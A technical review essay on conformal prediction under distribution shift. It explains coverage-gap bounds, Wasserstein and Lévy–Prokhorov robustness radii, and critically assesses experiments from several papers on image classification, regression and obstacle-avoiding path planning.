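A threshold with coverage u before the shift has coverage h(u) afterwards. The function h is also the CDF of the test scores' ranks, where the rank of a test score is the fraction of calibration scores at or below it. Without a shift, the ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The integral is therefore the W₁ distance between the distribution of the ranks and the uniform distribution, and it does not depend on the units of the score.

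When every exponential score rises by 0.2, the total gap is 9.1 percentage points, although the loss at the 90% threshold is only 2.2. The total gap is larger because it weights all coverage levels equally, and thresholds with low coverage lose much more. The ranks have density 1 before the shift, so the triangle argument applied to them bounds the gap at any threshold by √(2 × total gap). This bound is 43 points here, compared with 63 for the original. The new bound is never weaker than the original, because the total gap is at most L × W₁.

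### Estimating the gap without test labels

Computing G requires labelled test data, and a user who has enough of it could recalibrate instead. In classification, though, the scores of all possible labels are available for every test input, and the true label's score must be one of them. Correia and Louizos form one distribution from the lowest score of each test input and another from the highest. If G_low and G_high are the CDFs of these distributions, then G_high ≤ G ≤ G_low.

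At each score, going from F to G by way of G_high gives |F − G| ≤ |F − G_high| + (G − G_high). Going by way of G_low gives |F − G| ≤ |F − G_low| + (G_low − G). In the average of these two bounds the unknown G cancels, leaving

|F − G| ≤ ½ × (|F − G_high| + |F − G_low| + G_low − G_high).

Averaging this over the calibration scores bounds the total gap. (As G lies between the other two CDFs, the larger of |F − G_high| and |F − G_low| is also a valid bound. It is never worse, and it is half as large when F is midway between them.)

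With 1,000 classes, the lowest and highest scores are usually far apart, so the bound is loose. Correia and Louizos also try a narrower pair of distributions. The lower one uses the score of a label drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, and the upper one uses the score of a label drawn at random. Nothing guarantees that the true scores lie between these two, although they mostly did in the experiments.

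The main use of the bound is to weight the calibration examples. An optimizer chooses the weights that minimize the bound, and the threshold is the quantile of the weighted scores. The inequality is proved for the true distributions, but the weights and densities are estimates. A small total gap also does not ensure coverage at the chosen α. Instead of a radius, the method relies on unlabelled test data and a pair of distributions that bracket the true scores. If only the labelling rule changes, the unlabelled data look the same, so the learned weights cannot respond to the shift.

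Correia and Louizos tested the method with a ResNet-50 and 90% target coverage. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at several levels of severity. iWildCam contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras, and the calibration and test images came from different cameras. Each run used 300 calibration images and 300 unlabelled test images. The table gives average coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

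| Threshold | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Estimated density ratios | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Learned weights, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Learned weights, narrower pair | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
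| Recalibrated on labelled test images | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

The learned weights recover most of the lost coverage but overshoot for mild corruption and fall short for severe corruption. The paper's more detailed table gives lower coverage for the same two methods on ImageNet-C, for example 79.5% instead of 84.0% for the narrower pair at severity 5. The last row shows that even perfectly calibrated prediction sets would need to contain hundreds of labels at that severity, because the classifier itself fails.

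A 2024 heuristic by Kasa and colleagues adjusts the threshold based on the model's uncertainty on the test inputs. It did about as well as the narrower pair on severe corruption. When the label frequencies also changed, its coverage at severity 5 dropped to 31%, while coverage with the learned weights stayed at 84%.

The rank-based version of the bound usually worked better than the W₁ version. On iWildCam, the average total gap was 0.132 with the ordinary threshold. Minimizing the W₁ version reduced it only to 0.125, while minimizing the rank-based version reduced it to 0.073 with the narrower pair.

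The bound is less useful as an estimate of the remaining gap. For Gaussian noise at severity 5, the total gap after weighting was 0.377 with the lowest and highest scores, and the bound was 0.445. The total gap can never exceed 0.5, so this bound barely narrows the range. These bounds also don't account for sampling error. With 300 examples from each distribution, the paper's correction for 95% confidence would add another 0.17.

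Correia and Louizos warn that reweighting can reduce coverage when there is little or no shift, and advise checking for shift first. With only 30 calibration images, reweighting brought almost no improvement. Adding calibration images helped more than adding unlabelled test images.

### A Wasserstein ball around the Beta law

The total gap gives every coverage level the same weight, but a user with a 90% target only cares about levels near 90%. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, study the coverage that a single calibration set produces. Without a shift, this realized coverage follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. With a shift, if the test score is independent of the calibration scores, realized coverage has the distribution of h(U), where U follows that Beta distribution and h is the same function as above.

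They center the Wasserstein ball on the Beta distribution rather than on P. If the distribution of realized coverage is within a W₁ distance ρ of the Beta distribution, average coverage is within ρ of the Beta distribution's mean, k/(n+1), because the means of two distributions can't differ by more than their W₁ distance. The bound has no square root or density L because the distance is already in units of coverage.

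That also limits the bound's usefulness. If a shift lowers coverage at every level, ρ is exactly the average coverage loss, so a user who knows ρ already knows that loss. The paper leaves estimating ρ from data to future work. Until then, users have to replace the radius with a known or assumed h.

The method is more informative about unlucky calibration sets. With 99 exponential calibration scores and a threshold at the 90th smallest, raising every test score by 0.2 gives h(u) = 1 − e^0.2 × (1 − u) for all but very low u. Average coverage again falls to 87.8%, and the share of calibration sets with coverage below 85% rises from 6% to 21%. The radius alone gives a much weaker result. Ramos and colleagues prove that, for every δ > 0, the share of calibration sets with coverage of at most t is no more than P(B ≤ t + δ) + ρ/δ, where B is the Beta-distributed coverage without shift. For t = 85%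 and ρ = 0.022, the best choice of δ gives an upper bound of about 89%.

In one example, prediction errors are normally distributed and the score is the absolute error. If the errors' standard deviation is 10% larger at test time, a first-order formula gives a coverage loss of 3.2 percentage points at the 90% threshold. The exact loss for a large calibration set is 3.5 points.

The same approach applies to dependent calibration data, which the LP guarantee excludes. Suppose 99 videos each supply ten nearly identical frames, giving 990 scores in all. The ordinary rank is 892, which falls within the 90th video when the videos are sorted by score. Average coverage is still 90%, but realized coverage follows the Beta distribution for 99 independent scores, so its standard deviation is 3 percentage points instead of the 1 point expected from 990 independent scores.

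For time series, Ramos and colleagues derive a bound whose explicit term shrinks like 1/√n. The bound also has an unspecified remainder that may shrink no faster, so it is an approximation, not a guaranteed limit. In simulations, the bound was close to the actual distances when calibration and test scores were weakly dependent, but very loose for small samples with strong dependence.

### Coverage at each input

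All of these gaps are averages over inputs, so they can be small even when coverage drops for some inputs, such as heavy parcels. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, consider the gap at each input x, for thresholds that vary with x, and average its size over the test inputs. They call this average the integrated coverage gap.

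Applying the square-root bound at each x gives a gap of at most √(2κL × w(x)). Here L bounds the density of the scores at every input, κ is the largest slope of the score with respect to the label (1 for absolute error), and w(x) is the W₁ distance between the two label distributions at x. To average over x, the paper replaces √w with w + ¼, which is never smaller. The resulting bound is

√(2κL) × (η × W₁ + ¼),

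where W₁ is now the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, and η is a constant unrelated to the η of WR-CP. With κ = L = 1, this allows a gap of 35 percentage points even when there is no shift. The extra ¼ is avoidable. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so √(2κLη × W₁) is also a valid bound, and it goes to zero with the distance.

The constant η can still make the bound useless. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 with label 0, and half are at 0.01 with label 1. If the labels swap, every label changes by 1, but moving each input by 0.01 turns the original joint distribution into the new one. The W₁ distance between them is therefore 0.01, so η must be at least 100.

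The method built on this bound uses a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns one distribution into another. The flow learns to turn test data back into calibration data. It has separate branches for inputs and labels, because the label of a test input is unknown:

1. Transform the test input with the input branch.
2. Build a prediction set for the transformed input with a method whose thresholds vary with the input. The experiments used conformalized quantile regression, which fits an interval to each input and then calibrates its width.
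3. Return every label that the label branch sends into this set.

A label is in the final set exactly when its transformed version is in the set from step 2, so the two sets have the same coverage. The main version also feeds a random number into the label branch to make it more flexible, and the same argument works for any given draw of that number.

The proof assumes that the flow reproduces the calibration distribution exactly and that the sets from step 2 have the right coverage at every input. Neither holds exactly in practice, and an appendix derives weaker coverage limits for imperfect flows. Like WR-CP, the method assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of known sources instead of assuming a known radius. It trains a single flow to map all the sources to the calibration distribution. The flow can't do this exactly if the sources have different input distributions, because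 its input branch is invertible and can't map different distributions to the same one. More data or longer training would not remove this error.

The experiments used nine regression datasets, including bike rentals, traffic, hospital records and influenza, with three sources each. Each of ten trials used 100 random mixtures as test sets, with a target coverage of 90%. The main measure was the largest deviation from 90% coverage in any slice containing at least 10% of the test inputs. The flow method had a smaller deviation than all five alternatives, which included WR-CP and conformalized quantile regression without the flow. Its deviation was close to that of conformalized quantile regression when there is no shift, where coverage still deviates from 90% in some slices.

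The prediction sets could be large because the label branch isn't given the source of a test case and has to allow for every possible source. A variant that uses information about the source produced much smaller sets with similar coverage.

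## How were the two radii set, and what did the experiments find?

Many Lévy–Prokhorov balls can contain the same shift, so a user has to choose among pairs of radii. Let P and Q be the distributions of the calibration and test scores. For each local radius ε, the smallest global radius ρ that puts Q in the ball around P is LP_ε(P, Q). As ε grows, this smallest ρ falls from the TV distance between P and Q at ε = 0 to zero when ε reaches their W_∞ distance.

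### Only increases in the score reduce coverage

The LP threshold rule doesn't need the ball to contain Q. Its proof uses only the inequality

F_Q(q) ≥ F_P(q − ε) − ρ for every threshold q,

which Aolaritei and colleagues derive from membership of the ball. Any pair of radii that satisfies it gives valid coverage. For a given ε, the smallest usable ρ is therefore

ρ*(ε) = the largest value of F_P(q − ε) − F_Q(q) over all q (strictly, the supremum).

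ρ*(ε) is never larger than LP_ε(P, Q), because Strassen's condition for the ball compares P and Q on every set of scores, while the inequality compares them only on sets of the form "all scores above q". In terms of transport, ρ*(ε) is the smallest fraction of mass that a coupling has to raise by more than ε. Mass that moves down is not counted. For example, if every score falls by 5, the W_∞ distance is 5, but the inequality holds with both radii at zero.

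### An example with ten scores on each side

Suppose we have these sorted scores:

- Calibration: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.8
- Test: 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.3, 6.0

For now, we treat each list as a complete distribution with mass 0.1 at every score. To find ρ* for ε = 0.1, we count the calibration scores up to each calibration score s and subtract the number of test scores up to s + 0.1. At s = 0.7, five calibration scores are up to 0.7 and three test scores are up to 0.8, a difference of two scores, or 0.2 of the mass. No other calibration score gives a larger difference, so ρ*(0.1) = 0.2.

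The table compares ρ* with the ρ that the LP ball needs. The thresholds are for 80% coverage, and each is the (0.8 + ρ)-quantile of the calibration scores plus ε.

| ε | ρ*(ε) | Threshold | LP_ε(P, Q) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | infinite | 0.8 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |

The ordinary threshold, 1.5, covers seven of the ten test scores. The lowest corrected threshold, 2.3, covers nine. It comes from the pair of radii that matches how the scores changed, with most rising by a few tenths and one ending up at 6.0. If ε = 0, the global radius ρ has to account for the small rises as well, and if ρ = 0, the local radius ε has to be large enough to reach the outlier.

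For a target of 80%, the radii ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0 give a threshold of 1.7, which is enough to reach that coverage. But this pair violates the inequality, because ρ*(0.2) = 0.2. For a target of 50%, it gives a threshold of 0.9, which covers 40% of the test scores. For a target of 90%, it gives 2.2, which covers 80%. Reaching the target at one coverage level therefore doesn't show that the radii are large enough for the shift.

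### Estimating the curve from data

With labelled test data, we can compute the test scores and estimate ρ*(ε) as in the example, but we have to allow for sampling error. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, adding

√(ln 40/(2n)) + √(ln 40/(2m))

to the estimate makes it large enough for every ε at once with 95% confidence, where n and m are the numbers of calibration and test scores. With ten scores on each side, this margin is 0.86, so the example would tell us almost nothing about the true distributions. With 1,000 on each side it is 0.086, which uses up most of the tolerated miss rate when α = 0.10. With 10,000 it is 0.027.

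These labels would usually be more useful for recalibration. Nine labelled examples from the test distribution are enough for ordinary conformal prediction to give a finite, valid threshold for 90% coverage without using radii. Estimating radii makes more sense when the labelled examples come from an earlier shift and the user expects the next shift to be no larger.

A cheaper estimate is available if the user can reproduce the corruption. Take labelled images that played no part in calibration, corrupt them, and count how many scores rise by more than a chosen ε. Pairing each image with its corrupted copy is a coupling, so the true fraction is a valid ρ. If 8 of 1,000 scores rise by more than ε, an exact binomial calculation gives ρ ≤ 1.4% with 95% confidence. (Here too, one could recalibrate on the corrupted images, but the radii also cover other shifts that satisfy the same inequality.)

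Without test labels, F_Q is unknown, so Correia and Louizos bound it using the lowest and highest scores over all possible labels. Using the highest score for every test input gives a valid ρ, but with 1,000 classes some label almost always has a very high score, so this ρ is close to 1. Unlabelled inputs can show that a ball around the data distribution is too small, because the joint distribution of inputs and labels moves at least as far as the input distribution, but not that it is large enough, because the labels can change while the inputs stay the same. Any upper limit on the shift must therefore come from knowledge of its cause, such as a sensor's maximum error.

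### Noise and wrong labels on MNIST and ImageNet

Aolaritei and colleagues set the two radii from the known causes of the shift in the simulated tests on MNIST and ImageNet. The classifiers were a simple ResNet for MNIST and a pre-trained ResNet-152 for ImageNet. The score was the negative logarithm of the label's probability, and the target coverage was 90%.

Only the test images had noise of up to u per pixel and a fraction p of wrong labels. In these units, u = 1 is one standard deviation of the pixel values. The paper set ρ = p and ε = 2u:

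| Wrong labels, p | Noise, u | ρ | ε | Quantile level | Effect of ε on the lowest probability admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 91% | divided by 1.6 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 1 | 92.5% | divided by 2.7 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 95% | divided by 7.4 |

The last column follows from the logarithm in the score. If the quantile alone admits labels with a probability of at least 10%, adding ε = 2 to the threshold lowers that minimum to about 1.4%.

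The paper compares the LP method with ordinary conformal prediction and with the chi-square method of Cauchois and colleagues, over 30 random splits into calibration and test data. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the settings became harsher. Both robust methods kept valid coverage in all three settings on both datasets. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the LP method's were significantly smaller on MNIST. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate coverage rates or set sizes.

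### The constant k = 2

If the score is Lipschitz with constant k, noise of size u gives a local radius of ku. Aolaritei and colleagues write that estimating k from the data gives "a rather loose bound" in practice, and that k = 2 was enough for valid coverage on all three datasets. They therefore chose k because it worked on the test data, without showing that the score is 2-Lipschitz.

The score almost certainly isn't Lipschitz with k = 2 if we measure distance by the largest change in any pixel. MNIST pixel values span about 3.2 standard deviations, so no two images are farther apart than that, and the score for the label "3" could differ by at most about 6.5 between them. A classifier that gives this label a probability of 99% on one image would then have to give it at least 0.15% on every other image, including a clear 7. Well-trained digit classifiers often give wrong digits far lower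 probabilities.

The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee coverage for these runs. Coverage probably held because the noise was random, whereas the Lipschitz bound allows for adversarial noise.

The choice ρ = p has a related gap. An image counts toward ρ if noise raises its score by more than 2u, but the wrong labels already account for all of ρ. There is a little slack because the wrong labels are random, so about a tenth of them fall on images that the threshold would have missed anyway. The count of corrupted images described above could close the gap. If noise of size u = 0.25 raised 8 of 1,000 scores by more than 0.5, then ρ = 0.01 + 0.014 = 0.024 would be justified for the mildest setting.

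Still, making one value of k work across noise levels and datasets is harder than tuning a radius for each. The same rule, ε = 2u, worked across a fourfold range of noise. This suggests that a user could find k on simulated noise and apply it to other levels of the same type of noise. It is weaker evidence that k would work for other types of noise, which the experiments did not include.

### How fair was the chi-square comparison?

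Cauchois and colleagues offer ways to estimate a plausible radius from the data, which they call well motivated but "still heuristic". Aolaritei and colleagues did not use them, saying that these methods need more computation and restrictive assumptions. Instead, they tuned the chi-square radius by hand for every combination of noise and label errors.

All three methods use the same score and differ only in the threshold. For any given split, a lower threshold gives smaller sets and lower coverage. A chi-square radius tuned to give exactly 90% coverage would therefore have produced the smallest sets of any threshold with valid coverage. The chi-square sets on MNIST were larger because the radius was larger than necessary, so their size isn't evidence that an LP ball describes the shift better.

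According to the paper, coverage was so sensitive to the chi-square radius that the smallest sufficient one was hard to find. This is plausible for MNIST. With the (t − 1)² form of the divergence and a target of 90%, radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 give quantile levels of 98.5%, 99.2% and 99.5%. A good digit classifier is confident and correct on nearly all images, so most scores are close to zero, while the few errors have scores of several units. At these levels, a small change in the quantile level can change the threshold a lot, whereas adding ε raises the threshold by a known amount.

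The experiment was also unusually easy for the LP method, because the simulated shift had exactly the form that an LP ball describes, and the experimenters knew both u and p.

### New cameras in iWildCam

The third dataset, iWildCam, consists of wildlife photographs with a real rather than simulated shift. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated a pre-trained ResNet-50 on images from the same cameras as the training data, taken on different dates, and tested it on images from other cameras. The test images differed in lighting, color, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each animal appeared.

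Since no noise level or error rate was available to set the radii, the paper plots coverage and set size over a grid of pairs, with ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02. Ordinary conformal prediction, where both radii are zero, had less than 90% coverage. Pairs along a curve in the grid reached exactly 90%, with prediction sets of about 7 of the 182 classes. Increasing either radius made the sets larger.

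The paper suggests choosing a pair from this curve to get the smallest sets. But coverage and set size depend on the radii only through the threshold. All pairs on the curve give essentially the same threshold, namely the 0.9-quantile of the test scores, and so the same prediction sets. Recalibrating on the labelled test images would have given this threshold directly. The figure of seven labels is thus a property of the classifier and the score, and it tells us little about LP balls. (On the same dataset, the recalibrated sets of Correia and Louizos contained 52 labels at 90% coverage.)

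The grid does not establish Aolaritei and colleagues' conclusion that LP balls can capture real shifts even when the user doesn't know how a shift divides into local and global parts. In the ten-score example, radii of 0.2 and 0 reached 80% coverage although the shift violated the inequality, and the same radii missed the 50% and 90% targets. The same could be true of the pairs on the iWildCam curve, because the paper tested only one target.

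The ball on the data is even less likely to have contained this shift. If different labels are more than ε apart, a total change of more than two percentage points in the animals' frequencies would exceed the largest ρ in the grid.

A stronger test would choose the radii on some new cameras and measure coverage on others. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* has a similar limitation in its tests with blurred images and turning vehicles.

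The first version of the paper by Aolaritei and colleagues, from February 2025, leaves estimating the radii ε and ρ to future work. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025. *When Environments Shift*, from February 2026, cites an "Algorithm 1" in their work as a way to estimate the radii from test data, but the first version does not contain that algorithm.

### Planning a path among moving obstacles

*When Environments Shift* uses the ball differently, to allow for the error of a model that generates calibration scores. In its experiment, a simulated vehicle has to reach a goal along a two-lane corridor without hitting two moving obstacles. Both obstacles come toward the vehicle, one in each lane.

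The planner predicts where the obstacles will go, surrounds each predicted position with a circular region, and looks for a path that avoids all the regions. In the closed-loop version, known as model predictive control, it carries out the first step of the plan, observes the obstacles again and replans. In the open-loop version, it plans only once, at the start.

The nonconformity score is the largest prediction error over all times, look-ahead steps and obstacles, after dividing each error by a constant that reflects its usual size. A single threshold on this score therefore gives regions that contain all the obstacles' positions for the whole drive with the chosen probability, here 90%. If the planner can find a path outside the regions at every step, the drive is safe with at least that probability.

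During calibration, the obstacles moved at speeds from 0.5 to 1.0 toward points near the middle of their lanes. Ten test environments used speeds from 0.55 to 1.05 and moved these points sideways, by 0.03 more in each successive environment. A ball large enough to contain all ten shifts could make the regions so large that no path remains.

The paper therefore generates new calibration scores for each environment. It measures the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period and gives this speed to a conditional diffusion model, a generative model that produces samples for a given context. The model was trained on the five even-numbered environments and tested on the other five. Its synthetic scores were closest to the real ones, in W₂ distance, when the input speed matched the environment. The ball then has to cover only the remaining difference between synthetic and real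 scores.

The experiment compares four planners:

| Planner | Calibration scores | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Case 0 | From one fixed environment | None |
| Case 1 | Synthetic, for the observed sideways speed | None |
| Case 2 | Synthetic, for the observed sideways speed | Estimated from test data |
| Case 3 | Synthetic, for the observed sideways speed | Calculated from the diffusion model's error |

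The paper explains both the f-divergence and the full LP corrections, but the experiment uses only W_∞ balls, so the correction adds the radius to the ordinary threshold. The results therefore can't show whether an f-divergence ball or a positive ρ would have done better.

With open-loop planning, Case 0 caused frequent safety violations. Case 1 also had violations, although its synthetic scores matched the environment. Cases 2 and 3 reached 90% coverage in all ten environments, with "near-perfect safety". As in the study by Aolaritei and colleagues, the exact rates appear only in a plot. Cases 1 and 2 are the useful comparison for judging the ball, because both use synthetic scores and only Case 2 adds a radius.

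Even the planners without a correction had fewer collisions with closed-loop planning, including where their coverage was poor. A collision happens only if an obstacle is well outside its prediction region and also in the vehicle's way, and replanning gives the vehicle a chance to react. Safety can therefore be much higher than coverage, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the prediction regions are valid.

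### Where the planning radii came from

The radius in Case 2 comes from labelled test data, in this case recorded obstacle paths, using an algorithm that the paper attributes to Aolaritei and colleagues. For an environment without such data, the paper proposes pooling data from the most similar known environments. This assumes that the diffusion model is about as accurate in the new environment as in those environments.

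A W_∞ distance is also difficult to estimate from a sample, because one extreme score can determine it. In the ten-score example, it is 3.2 entirely because of the test score of 6.0. Without further assumptions, a sample gives no upper confidence limit on W_∞, because a tiny fraction of scores could lie even farther away without appearing in it. For coverage, a small positive ρ would avoid this problem by letting the user ignore the most extreme scores.

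Case 3 computes an upper bound on a W₂ distance instead of estimating the distance itself. A theorem converts the diffusion model's average error in predicting noise, measured on a small set of real prediction errors, into this bound. The experiment uses the bound as the radius of a W_∞ ball. But W_∞ can be far larger than W₂, so a W₂ bound does not justify the W_∞ correction. In the exponential example, a radius of 0.2 required a threshold of 3.46 for a W₂ ball but only 2.50 for a W_∞ ball. An LP ball that contains the W₂ ball would give a valid correction.

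A second difficulty is that the model generates the error for each time, look-ahead step and obstacle separately, but the score is the largest of these errors. Even if each error has the right distribution, the maximum may not. For example, if a drive has 100 errors and each has a 1% chance of being large, at least one is large in 63% of drives when the errors are independent, but in only 1% when large errors always occur together. Large errors in a real drive tend to occur together, so generating errors separately may make the synthetic scores too high, which would help coverage. A distance bound for each error does not show whether the maximum has the right distribution.

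The good results in Case 3 therefore show that its radii were large enough in these ten simulated environments, but the bound does not guarantee good results elsewhere. The safety guarantee also doesn't cover obstacles that react to the vehicle's plan, a case the paper leaves to future work.

Generating the scores also takes time. Path planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed under half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. The paper describes this as fast enough for real-time use, based on a limit of one second. But the simulated vehicle moves in steps of 125 milliseconds, so a planner that needed close to half a second would fall behind if it generated new scores at every step.
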